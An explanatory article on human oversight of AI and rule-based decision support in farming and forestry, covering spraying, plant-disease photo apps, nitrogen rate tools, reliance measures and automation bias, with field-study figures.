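# Human oversight of AI decision support in agriculture and forest management

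## What does it mean to oversee AI advice on a farm or in a forest?

AI decision support in agriculture and forest management is software that recommends an action or raises an alert and leaves the decision to a person. Farmers use it for decisions about fertiliser, water, spraying and sick animals, and forest workers use it to choose which trees to fell and where to cut the stems. Human oversight means that the person has both the ability and the duty to check a recommendation, and can accept, change or reject it before it does harm.

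Much of this software is simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Many of the best field studies tested fixed rules or mathematical optimisers without machine learning. Those studies are good evidence of how people respond to a computer's advice, but weak evidence of how accurate today's AI is.

### A spraying decision, from leaf to harvest

Fungicide can control Septoria tritici blotch, a leaf disease of wheat in wet climates, if the timing is right. Spraying too early gives weaker protection, while spraying too late makes the fungicide less effective at curing infections. Danish farmers usually spray winter wheat two or three times a season, according to Aarhus University's *Risk models may reduce the use of fungicides against septoria*, so control depends heavily on choosing those few dates well.

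*Can Decision Support Systems Help Improve the Sustainable Use of Fungicides* (2022) reports a trial of three tools at three sites in northern Germany from 2019 to 2021. The easiest to follow is the IPM-Wheat Model, a set of fixed rules that plant scientists developed. Someone inspects leaves in the field at regular intervals, and sensors record rain and leaf wetness. The software compares these readings with thresholds and advises spraying when the readings cross them. Septoria has a long latency period, so counting diseased leaves is not enough. The software also checks for 3 litres of rain per square metre followed by at least 36 hours with leaf wetness above 98%, which marks the probable moment of infection.

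ISIP, a public system, uses similar thresholds and a weather model to assign a colour: red for a probable infection, yellow for a possible one, green for an improbable one, and grey when the crop's growth stage rules out spraying. Xarvio Field Manager is a commercial product of BASF, which also makes fungicides. It combines regional disease observations with weather data and the farmer's own entries, but the researchers could not get details of how it processes this information.

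The farmer then considers the advice alongside what else she knows, such as the wheat variety, the forecast, the wheat price and whether the ground is firm enough for a sprayer this week. She can spray as advised, wait, change the dose or do nothing. Some tools give her more than a yes-or-no answer. The Australian app SeptoriaTriticiWM shows best-case, worst-case and most likely financial returns from spraying, according to the Western Australian Government's *New digital disease management tool to support grain growers*. The state's agriculture department, DPIRD, warns that the app leaves out some factors that affect infection and fungicide performance, and calls its output a guide.

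The results of spraying decisions show up at harvest. In the German trial, four routine sprays raised yields by an average of 18% compared with no spraying, but the gain ranged from 2% to 43% depending on site, year and variety. Where the researchers sprayed only on the tools' advice, they used about half as much fungicide, with no statistically significant loss of yield. They followed every recommendation exactly, so the trial measured the value of the advice without a person deciding whether to follow it. Trained staff also inspected the leaves every week. Farmers often struggle to diagnose these diseases, and the researchers name this as a common reason for refusing such tools.

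### Kinds of advice and kinds of software

A recommendation names an action, such as spraying a particular field this week. An alert reports a condition and leaves the person to work out the response. ISIP's red and a message that a cow may be ill are both closer to alerts. With automatic action, nobody has to respond. *Irrigation with Artificial Intelligence* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews systems that detect soil moisture and water the field automatically, and others that only advise. A farmer can still oversee an automatic system by setting the moisture limit or shutting the valve, but the system does not need her approval for each decision.

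What happens when the person does nothing also matters. A farmer who ignores a recommendation to spray has in effect rejected it. But a harvester, which fells trees, strips their branches and cuts the stems into logs, will usually make the cut its computer proposes unless the operator intervenes.

Software varies in how much of it a person can check. Anyone with a notebook and a rain gauge can check fixed rules, like the wheat thresholds. Scientists' simulation models are grouped with fixed rules here because people wrote their equations, although the calculations are long. *A foliar disease model for use in wheat disease management* (Audsley, Milne and Paveley, 2006), for example, calculates the course of leaf disease from weather and field observations. An optimiser searches many possible actions for the one with the highest value under given prices and limits. Harvester computers do this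 for bucking, which means cutting a felled stem into logs of chosen lengths. The operator can question the price list or the measured diameter, but has little way to question the search.

A learned model has no hand-written rule that a person can look up. Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence in farming* that the algorithm adjusts the weights on its variables using example data, and that deep neural networks have so many layers and parameters that the result is a black box. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are learned models that produce text. They can answer a farmer's question fluently whether or not the answer is right.

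### Who does the checking

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk, and they insist that an organisation must assign the job explicitly. Their worked examples come from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Explicit assignment fits a hospital better than a family farm, where nobody appoints the farmer to oversee her own spraying app. She is both its user and its overseer, which the framework allows, and she also bears the consequences of mistakes.

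Their account of what an overseer needs applies better here: information about the case, the skill to notice and interpret warning signs, the authority to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. People on farms and in forests have these in very different amounts. A farmer usually has a few days to decide on a spray and knows the field best, but has many other jobs to do. A crop adviser sees many farms, which helps in spotting odd recommendations, but sees each field only on visits. An extension officer, a public adviser to farmers, may have to judge advice for a field he has never seen. A forester choosing trees to fell can often take weeks and walk the stand, though perhaps not all of it. A harvester operator has only seconds per stem, but can see bends and damage from the cab that the computer's measurements may miss. These are rough orders of magnitude, and good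 measurements of the time and information each person has are hard to find.

Oversight also depends on how the advice reaches the farmer. Gardezi and colleagues point out that a farmer can question a crop consultant but has little or no chance to question a recommendation sent straight to a phone, and may misread it. They also report industry concern that farmers treat AI recommendations as more scientific than they are. Farmers are also not always free to choose whether to follow the advice. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* that EU law obliges farmers to follow guidelines under which they should use pesticide only above a certain level of infestation. A farmer who sprays when a threshold-based tool advises against it may therefore be going against those guidelines as well.

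### Right or wrong, followed or not

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment unrelated to farming. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right in 75% of the cases. The percentages below are shares of all decisions, averaged over the four versions of the screen the experiment compared.

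| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance (54.2%) | Under-reliance (20.8%) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (15.3%) | Error avoided (9.7%) |

Reliance means acting on a recommendation, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. The aim is to avoid both, which requires the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026) and to act on the difference.

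An override means rejecting or changing a recommendation after considering it, which is narrower than the right-hand column. A farmer who never opened the app has not overridden its advice. It would be a mistake to count him with one who read the advice, walked the field and disagreed, although a spray record alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias are possible explanations for the two bad cells, though they are easily misused as names for them. Algorithm aversion is preferring human advice to a computer's when the computer performs as well or better. A farmer who rejects good advice because the sprayer is broken is not showing algorithm aversion. Massfeller and colleagues test for it in wheat farming by giving farmers past success rates for a human adviser and an AI tool, then asking what they would pay for each one's advice.

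Automation bias is accepting an output without enough checking because a computer produced it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses a definition from earlier psychology, which calls it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong output, such as spraying clean wheat because the screen is red. It can also lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the software missed, such as staying out of the field because the screen is green. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support, including both missing and false alerts, raised them by 86.6%.

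### What an acceptance rate leaves open

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow, is the easiest number to collect, but on its own it is close to useless as a measure of oversight. In an example from Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. All their decisions are right if they reject only the incorrect recommendations, but just 33.3% are right if they reject only correct ones.

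For any yes-or-no choice, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the share that people follow, and *x* the share that are both. The share of correct decisions is then 1 − *p* − *r* + 2*x*. The acceptance rate is only *r*, so it can't determine this share by itself. In the used-car experiment, *p* was 75% and *r* was 69.5%, so the share of correct decisions could have been anywhere from 44.5% to 94.5%. Participants reached 63.9%, but would have reached 75% by following every recommendation. About two in three of their overrides rejected good advice. Random overrides would have done so three times in four, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

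People can also accept AI advice more often while getting worse at catching its errors. When Mishra and colleagues showed people the model's separate outputs for the photographs and the specifications, they followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Because the advice was usually right, the share of correct decisions still rose by 2.2 points, though this increase was not statistically significant.

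Accepting a recommendation does not always mean relying on it. A farmer who always sprays in the third week of May has not relied on an app that recommends the same week. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly compares each person's decision before the advice with the one after it, but farm records will rarely include the earlier decision.

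### Weather, and the option nobody took

All of this assumes that someone can tell which advice was right. In the car experiment, three automotive experts had independently determined that. On a farm, the answer depends partly on weather that comes after the decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the general problem with two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. If advice is judged by its outcome, following it was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nothing distinguished the two at the time. The same could happen with two neighbouring wheat fields if a local thunderstorm hit only one of them. In the German trial, rainfall over the observation period ranged from 75 to 236 litres per square metre across sites and years.

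Fok and Weld would instead judge the strategy, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when it should be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. That seems the fairer standard for farming, but it requires decent estimates of how well the tool and the farmer perform, and these build up slowly with two or three sprays a year. Massfeller (2025), in *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers’ risk assessment*, also points to the time lag after each decision. A harvester operator handles far more stems in a shift than a farmer makes spraying decisions in a year, and could learn much faster if anyone reported back which cuts had been right.

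Whether spraying pays also depends on the price of wheat. In the less susceptible of the two German varieties, the sprays that ISIP recommended paid for themselves only when wheat sold above €9.03 per 100 kilograms. The European price has been as low as €7.94 since 2000.

In real use, as Jakubik and colleagues note, people observe the true outcome only for the option they chose, which makes the rejected option hard to judge. After a good harvest, a farmer who sprayed does not know whether the fungicide was responsible, and one who refused to spray does not know whether spraying would have paid. Researchers can use control plots to compare the options. El Jarroudi and colleagues (2015), for example, compared advised spraying, two routine programmes and no treatment at four locations in Luxembourg over ten years. A farmer can make a smaller comparison by leaving a strip unsprayed, but will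 lose some yield. In forestry, nobody can cut the same stem twice, although a computer can recalculate the alternatives if it has recorded the stem's shape.

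## What kinds of errors do automated recommendations make?

One harvest rarely shows whether advice was wrong, so anyone checking a recommendation has to consider what could have gone wrong in producing or delivering it. Most errors in farm advice have one of six causes: a bad measurement, a model used outside the conditions its developers built it for, missing information, the wrong objective, a violated legal or practical constraint, or advice that comes too late. The causes overlap, and one bad recommendation can have several, but telling them apart is useful because farmers are much better placed to notice some than others.

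### Six causes of wrong advice

Software can calculate correctly and still give a wrong recommendation if it starts from a bad measurement. Some sensors use the light reflected by corn (maize) leaves to estimate how much nitrogen the crop needs. *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt* (Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues, 2020) lists several things that distort the reading, including bare soil between the plants, a very dense canopy and a shortage of sulphur. The sensor also needs well-fertilised corn as a reference. In the same trials, two ways of choosing that reference gave recommendations that differed by an average of about 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

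A model with good inputs can also fail when it is used outside the region where it was developed. Maize-N, a simulation of soil and crop growth, was developed in the western US Corn Belt and did badly when Ransom and colleagues ran it across eight Midwestern states. Conditions also change over time. Science Societies' *Nitrogen application for optimized corn yield in the USA* reports that the most profitable nitrogen rate has risen by 2.7 kg per hectare a year over the past three decades. If that trend continued, a tool that was right on average would recommend about 27 kg per hectare too little after ten years without an update.

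Recommendations can also be wrong because the system lacks relevant information. A soil nitrate test before planting may be accurate on the day, but if heavy rain then washes the nitrate away, the fertilizer recommendation will be too low. Similarly, a harvester's computer can give the wrong recommendation for a rotten stem if it measures only the outside.

Software gives poor recommendations when its objective doesn't match what the farmer needs. Most of the nitrogen tools in the eight-state comparison are designed to reach a target yield, although the fertiliser needed to produce the last few kilograms of grain can cost more than that grain sells for. A tool designed to maximise profit can leave out the nitrate that ends up in rivers.

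Automated recommendations often get constraints and timing wrong together. Gardezi and colleagues describe a system that chooses the amount and date of fungicide for fresh produce, where the date matters because no residue should remain at harvest. If the ground is too wet for a sprayer that week and the farmer sprays late, the produce may carry residue even though she followed the advice as closely as she could. A chatbot that recommends a product banned on that crop breaks a legal constraint more directly. Some advice is late by design, such as advice based on a nitrate test done four to six weeks after planting to capture nitrogen that the soil has released since spring. Wet fields delay the sampling, the laboratory needs time, and the farmer has a short period in which to fertilise a lot of land.

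Nobody seems to have measured who notices which error, so the last two columns below are inferences from how each error arises.

| Cause | How it would show in the field | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bad measurement | Advice jumps between similar fields, or from one day to the next | Whoever took the reading, by repeating it |
| Model outside its conditions | Advice is wrong in the same direction on field after field | An adviser or researcher who compares many farms |
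| Missing information | Advice ignores flooding, manure or damage on the site | The farmer, if it is visible; nobody, if it is next week's rain |
| Wrong objective | The crop may look excellent | Whoever reads the accounts or measures nitrate in the stream |
| Broken constraint | Nobody can carry out the advice, or the law forbids it | A farmer or adviser who knows the rules and the machinery |
| Late advice | The disease or the crop has passed the stage the advice assumes | The farmer, usually at once |

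The same causes can produce a false alarm about a cow or a wrong species on a forest map, but the two best-measured cases involve crops.

### Plant disease from photographs

An app that identifies plant diseases from photographs uses a model trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Its developers then test it on pictures they held back. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, a high score is weak evidence that the app will be accurate on photographs from other fields.

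PlantVillage, the most widely used collection, has 54,306 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, mostly against plain backgrounds. PlantDoc has only about 2,500 images, some of them from the web, with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained a model on PlantVillage and tested it on both collections. They measured F1, which combines sensitivity (the share of real cases a system flags) with positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct) and is low if either is low. They averaged it so that rare diseases counted as much as common ones. F1 for disease was 99.07% on PlantVillage and 12.88% on PlantDoc.

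Much of this drop came from errors in identifying the crop, which the model does before diagnosing disease. Its F1 score for crop identification alone fell from 99.67% to 24.11%. An app that asked farmers what they had planted would avoid some of these errors, though the results do not show how many.

One explanation is that a plain background lets a model succeed for the wrong reasons. *TinyCNN* (2026) used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. When its model moved from PlantVillage to PlantDoc, those parts shifted from the leaf to the background, and accuracy fell sharply. But the two collections also differ in camera, light and region, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the background.

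Training on field photographs helps a great deal. *AgriPath* (2026) compared convolutional neural networks (a standard kind of image model) trained on laboratory images, field images or both. The table gives its F1 scores alongside those of Nalwanga and colleagues. "Curated" means PlantVillage or laboratory images, and "field" means PlantDoc or *AgriPath*'s own field images.

| Training images | F1, curated (%) | F1, field (%) |
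|---|---|---|
| Nalwanga and colleagues: PlantVillage only | 99.1 | 12.9 |
| Same model: PlantDoc only | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| Same model: six collections pooled | 98.9 | 39.6 |
| *AgriPath*: laboratory only | above 96 | below 7 |
| Same study: field only | about 13 | up to 78.8 |
| Same study: laboratory and field | about 97 | 70–75 |

Nalwanga and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on the coverage and diversity of the data than on the design of the model. Their pooled model, though, scored worse on PlantDoc than a model trained on PlantDoc alone, even though its training set included PlantDoc images. This may be because PlantDoc made up less than 2% of the pool, or because the pooled model had more crops and diseases to choose from. Simply adding pictures from elsewhere may not help a particular farm much.

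Better models have narrowed the gap between laboratory and field accuracy but haven't closed it. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that vision transformers, a newer design that uses context from the whole image, handled field photographs better than convolutional networks did. *A100* (2026), a model pretrained on agricultural images, reached 99.96% accuracy on PlantVillage's laboratory images but 64.89% on PlantDoc's field photographs. *GreenAid*, an app with 98.74% accuracy on laboratory images, is unlikely to match that figure in the field without adaptation, according to its developers.

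A working farm is a better test than PlantDoc, which is a collection of pictures. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) took 14 models trained on public photographs and tested them in a commercial peach orchard in Spain. Twelve did worse there, and the average F1 fell by about a quarter. The researchers had cropped the pictures to single leaves, so cluttered backgrounds probably don't explain much of the drop. After they retrained the models on leaves from the orchard, the best one reached 94.6% accuracy there.

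That is encouraging, but the test set held fewer than 40 leaves, so each leaf accounted for nearly three percentage points. The orchard was also under pest and disease control, and the researchers found no bacterial spot or mites when they sampled it. They therefore tested the models on healthy leaves, torn leaves, leaves with insect holes and leaves stressed by causes such as drought, but not on leaves with infectious disease.

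Even scores on field photographs can be too high if pictures from the same field are in both the training set and the test set. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) reports that this leakage is common in existing studies. The researchers assembled 223,073 images of cucumber, tomato and eggplant from 23 fields and kept the training fields separate from the test fields. For a few diseases, they could separate the training and test images only by season.

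### An app, extension officers and farmers

An inaccurate app could still be useful if the people who would otherwise make the diagnosis were less accurate. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for cassava in East Africa in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*. Nuru is a phone app that uses a learned model and works offline. The test covered mosaic disease, brown streak disease and green mite damage. Sixty people (researchers, extension officers and farmers, half of each group trained in cassava pests) had 15 seconds to diagnose each of 170 leaf images. The team then pointed the app at the same images on a laptop screen. The correct answers came from a consensus of ten cassava experts.

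Trained extension officers got 49% right and untrained officers 32%, while trained farmers got 23% and untrained farmers 12%. The study's abstract gives higher ranges, 40–58% for officers and 18–31% for farmers. The 2018 version of Nuru averaged 40% across four phones, ranging from 30% to 54% depending on the phone. The 2020 version averaged 65% across five phones, higher than officers or farmers scored in either set of figures.

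These results are old by the standards of image recognition, and some of the researchers helped to build the app. The groups all judged the same images rather than live plants. In a field, a farmer can turn a leaf over, look at the rest of the plant and take longer than 15 seconds, so the test may well understate what people can do. Still, a farmer who recognises a quarter of the symptoms is not much of a safeguard against an app's mistakes. Training can help. A short course raised the average score of 30 Kenyan extension officers from 35% to 50%, but 50 farmers hardly improved, and two weeks of using the app did not measurably raise the officers' scores further.

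A separate field test of Nuru used 50 plants that two researchers had diagnosed. From single leaves, the app identified mosaic disease in 59% of leaves from plants that had it, but brown streak in only 21%. It did worst on mild symptoms, identifying 37% for mosaic disease and 13% for brown streak. Some leaves from diseased plants had no symptoms, because brown streak shows mainly on lower leaves and mite damage on upper ones. When the researchers used six leaves per plant, the app found 93% of mosaic and mite damage cases and 73% of brown streak cases.

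Checking more leaves can also cause more healthy plants to be wrongly flagged, which these figures don't show because they cover only affected plants. Specificity, the share of non-cases a system leaves unflagged, was 90% for single leaves from healthy plants. If one flagged leaf is enough to flag the plant, and errors on different leaves are independent, checking six leaves would wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of healthy plants. The true figure would be lower if errors cluster on the same plants, and it is very uncertain because the test included only five healthy plants. Wrongly flagged plants may be destroyed, since one standard treatment is to pull up infected plants.

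Photographs cannot show an infection that has no visible symptoms. Mrisho and colleagues compared two experts' diagnoses with laboratory virus tests on 75 plants. The experts had judged nine of the 44 plants carrying brown streak viruses to be free of the disease.

### The economically optimal nitrogen rate

Naming a disease has a right answer that a laboratory can often supply. A fertiliser rate has one only after someone has chosen an objective. The usual choice is profit. The first kilograms of nitrogen on a hungry crop raise the yield a lot, later ones raise it less, and eventually more nitrogen adds nothing. If Y(N) is the yield from N kilograms of nitrogen, *p* the price of grain and *c* the price of nitrogen, then profit before other costs is

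*p* × Y(N) − *c* × N.

Profit is highest at the economically optimal nitrogen rate, where one more kilogram of nitrogen adds *c*/*p* kilograms of grain (*c* is the price of a kilogram of nitrogen and *p* the price of a kilogram of grain). Ransom and colleagues used prices of $0.88 per kilogram of nitrogen and $0.158 per kilogram of corn, so the last kilogram of nitrogen had to add about 5.6 kg of grain to cover its cost. The rate with the highest yield is always at least as high as this, because yield peaks where more nitrogen adds no more grain.

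A single nitrogen rate gives only one point on the yield curve, so the researchers grew corn at eight rates, from 0 to 315 kg per hectare, on 49 sites in eight states between 2014 and 2016. They fitted a curve to the yields at each site and calculated the optimal rate. When they applied all the nitrogen at planting, the optimum averaged 169 kg per hectare but ranged from 0 to 315 kg across sites.

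### How close the tools came

The 31 "tools" in the comparison include many counted twice (once for nitrogen at planting, once for a split application), as well as the rate that the farmer or research station normally used. The tools were formulas, soil tests, averages of past trials, a crop simulation and a leaf sensor, and none used machine learning.

Only 10 of the 31 produced recommendations that rose and fell with the optimum from site to site, and the best accounted for 20% of the variation. Several yield-goal formulas, which multiply the expected yield by a fixed amount of nitrogen, tended to recommend more nitrogen for sites that needed less. The table shows some of the results for nitrogen at planting. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

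| Method | Average error (kg/ha) | Typical error (kg/ha) | Sites within 30 kg/ha of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin soil nitrate test | −5 | 71 | 34% |
| MRTN, based on regional trials | +16 | 77 | 39% |
| Farmer's usual rate | +24 | 88 | 31% |
| Maize-N simulation | −70 | 126 | 18% |
| Indiana yield-goal formula | +73 | 127 | 14% |

The 31 tools came within 30 kg of the optimum at 13% to 44% of sites, depending on the tool. Applying the average optimum of 169 kg everywhere would have given a typical error of 83 kg, the standard deviation of the optimum across sites. Only three of the planting-time tools had a smaller error, and they were tested on slightly fewer sites. Nobody could have known the average in advance, but the comparison suggests that most of the tools added little information about individual fields.

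The Maize-N simulation was meant to use soil and weather data from each site to estimate how much nitrogen fertiliser the maize needed. Four sites needed little or no nitrogen, and at planting the simulation identified two of them. It also wrongly marked five other sites as needing none, so only two of its seven "no fertiliser needed" recommendations were correct.

Large errors in the recommended nitrogen rate did not always cause large losses. With every tool except Maize-N, average profit was $50 to $154 per hectare below the best possible, and the differences among these tools were mostly not statistically significant. Profit changes slowly near the optimal rate, and 60 kg of nitrogen beyond what the crop needs costs only about $53. Maize-N usually recommended too little nitrogen, and its average shortfall was $269 per hectare.

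The tools performed worse on environmental measures. Ransom and colleagues estimated how much nitrogen each recommendation would leave available to escape from the soil, and valued it at the cost of keeping nitrate out of water. Yield-goal formulas did worst, and the most harmful tool cost $185 per hectare more than the optimum. A farmer comparing her profits with her neighbours' would have little reason to suspect such a formula, because most of the cost falls on other people.

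### What has followed

Machine learning has not yet clearly improved on this record. *Application of machine learning methodologies* (2018) tried to predict the optimum directly. Ransom (2023), in *Combining Corn N Recommendation Tools for an Improved Economical Optimal*, used machine learning to combine several tools on the same 49 trials, and described the improvements from earlier attempts of all kinds as modest. The optimum depends on the slope of the yield curve, so a model can predict yield quite accurately and still recommend a poor rate.

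*Delta yield predicts nitrogen fertilizer requirements for corn in US production systems* used 486 trials to develop a method based on how much fertiliser raises the yield, and reports an average error of 33 kg per hectare. This appears far better than the earlier tools, but the error is for the rate at which yield stops rising, not the economic optimum. The method also excluded fields that did not respond to nitrogen and fields where yield rose steadily with every addition, and several of the earlier tools failed on extreme fields. Iowa now runs hundreds of trials on working farms. The Manure Scoop's *What do Iowa Nitrogen Innovative on-farm trials say about optimal N rate* (2026) reviews nearly 500 of them from 2023 and 2024, and still gives "it depends" as the answer to how much nitrogen a corn crop needs.

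### When thousands of farms share an error

A tool's error on a particular field has two parts, one shared by all the fields where people use it and one specific to that field. The eight-state results give a rough estimate of each part, because the squared typical error equals the square of the average error plus the variance around it. The shared part makes up about 33% of the squared error for the Indiana yield-goal formula and about 7% for farmers' usual rates.

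The part of the error that all users share adds up as the number of users grows. If 1,000 farms with 100 hectares of corn each used the Indiana formula, with the average error found in the trials, together they would apply 7,300 tonnes too much nitrogen. If they instead made independent errors of about 85 kg per hectare, some too high and some too low, the total would typically be off by only about 270 tonnes.

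Farmers' mistakes aren't really independent, however. Nitrogen is cheap compared with the yield a farmer loses by running short, so farmers tend to apply too much. The usual rates in the trials were 24 kg too high on average, and that excess would still come to 2,400 tonnes on the imaginary farms. In Practical Farmers of Iowa's 2025 trials, 19 of 27 could have saved money by cutting the rate. Even independent mistakes cancel only in the total, and a field with too little nitrogen still loses yield when another field gets too much.

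An error shared by many farms is harder to notice from a single farm. A farmer who makes her own mistake may see that her neighbour's crop looks better, but if the neighbour uses the same tool, both crops suffer in the same way. She could test several rates every year, but if the tool's errors varied as much as those of the Indiana formula, she would need about eight seasons to be reasonably sure of an average error that size, whereas the combined data from the 49 sites showed it in three. An adviser who sees many farms has a better chance of noticing the error, unless he also relies on the tool.

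Errors in a widely used method can last a long time. The yield-goal method dates from the early 1970s. According to *Using on-farm precision experimentation data to analyse maximum return to nitrogen*, recent research has found that the original method rested on scant data, questionable omissions and flawed statistics. Most Corn Belt universities dropped it in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Ransom and colleagues report that growers still use it widely because it is simple. Image models could also repeat the same error across users. An app that misses mild brown streak will tend to miss it for every user, at the stage when removing infected plants would do most to stop the disease spreading.

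One advantage of software is that a single correction can reach every user. On the one phone model used in both rounds of the Nuru test, the app's score rose from 34% with the 2018 version to 68% with the 2020 version. But someone has to find the fault first. Gardezi and colleagues point out that a recommendation often combines data, models and equipment from several companies, so it can be very hard to establish which part went wrong and who has to fix it.

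## Why keep a person in the decision, and when does that reduce errors?

A fault in widely used software can mislead thousands of farms until somebody notices, and the usual safeguard is to leave each decision to a person on site. The four main arguments for this are that the person may see things the sensors miss, that she can stop an irreversible mistake, that she knows aims that are not in the model, and that someone has to answer for the result. All four have some force, but none shows that checking reduces errors. That depends on how often she corrects bad advice and how often she spoils good advice, and even a conscientious reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects.

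### What a person can add

The strongest argument for keeping a person in the decision is probably that they may have information the software lacks. A farmer knows that the bottom of the field flooded last week, and an operator can see rot that a harvester's sensors don't measure. Software often has no way to recognise that it lacks such facts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not pass the case to a person unless its designers built in a way to do so. The report's examples come from fields such as policing, medicine and transport, not farming. In one, from 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

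However, people can also judge worse than the system they check. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, companies often install software because it does the job better than the person who will then supervise it. An operator can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, only whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. That seems too pessimistic for farming, because a farmer can tell that her field is under water without rerunning a disease model. But it fits an extension officer who must approve a fertiliser rate for a field he has never seen, knowing only the numbers the software used.

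Seeing the advice first can also change a person's judgement. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. A farmer who examines a leaf after seeing her phone's diagnosis may be influenced in the same way, which would make her opinion less useful as an independent check.

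A person should check a decision before an irreversible step because nobody can put back a felled tree or remove fungicide residue from lettuce that is already in the shops. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential while a system is running, because a person can still intervene before its output takes effect. Someone who inspects a sample of decisions afterwards may find an error too late to prevent the harm. But waiting for a person can also do irreversible harm. Septoria keeps spreading while a farmer decides whether to spray, and a cow with an untreated infection gets worse. Irreversibility therefore favours a check mainly where doing nothing is the safer default. This is usually true of felling, because the tree can still be felled next month, but less true of spraying during a fast epidemic.

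A person can also consider aims that the developers left out. A forest owner may want to keep an old oak that an optimiser counts as timber, and a farmer may accept a lower average profit to avoid a ruinous year. Both can override the recommendation without having to express these aims as a formula.

The owner's aims may be part of the problem. The EDPS reports an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Similarly, a farmer who adds 30 kg of nitrogen to the recommended rate to be safe may be protecting her yield at the expense of people who drink the water downstream.

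Finally, someone has to answer for the result. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) count accountability among the ethical reasons for oversight. If a crop carries illegal residues, a buyer or inspector needs a person who can explain what happened. But it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. The EDPS warns organisations against using the overseer as a scapegoat, and compares this to aviation, where the label "pilot error" often hides inadequate training or poorly designed controls.

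The same can happen with farm software because so many companies contribute to it. Gardezi and colleagues warn of "organized irresponsibility", in which nobody is sure who must deal with the consequences. A licence clause that leaves the final decision to the farmer may then do more to determine who bears a loss than to prevent it.

### Checking in name only

These arguments also assume that the person examines the recommendation. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A farmer on her own land has no such manager, but an employed adviser or a contractor's harvester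 operator might.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person examined a recommendation before approving it. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. An acceptance rate alone can't show how carefully people reviewed the recommendations.

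People also tire, and their vigilance tends to fall when errors are rare, so they may watch a better tool less closely. Checking can be unpleasant too. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, just under 15 seconds per answer. The participants often went through every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The researchers studied how people experienced the task, not how many errors they caught, so the results show why a reviewer might give up but not how often this happens.

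The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight: two about technology, seven about how people interact with it, and three about people. The right-hand column below illustrates each one with a farm or forest example that is not from the EDPS.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail on a farm or in a forest |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A worker takes leaf readings just after rain |
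| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A photo app names a disease when hail has torn the leaf |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | A field marked red makes harmless spots look like disease |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | An adviser forwards every recommendation unchanged |
| The person has the authority to decide | A contractor tells operators never to change the computer's cuts |
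| A person and a machine together work better | A farmer averages a good fertiliser rate with her own bad guess |
| The person has a workable way to override | The saw cuts before the operator can reach the control |
| Explanations improve oversight | An app gives a clear, plausible reason for the wrong dose |
| Oversight makes up for the system's defects | A company sells an inaccurate app and tells users to ask an agronomist |
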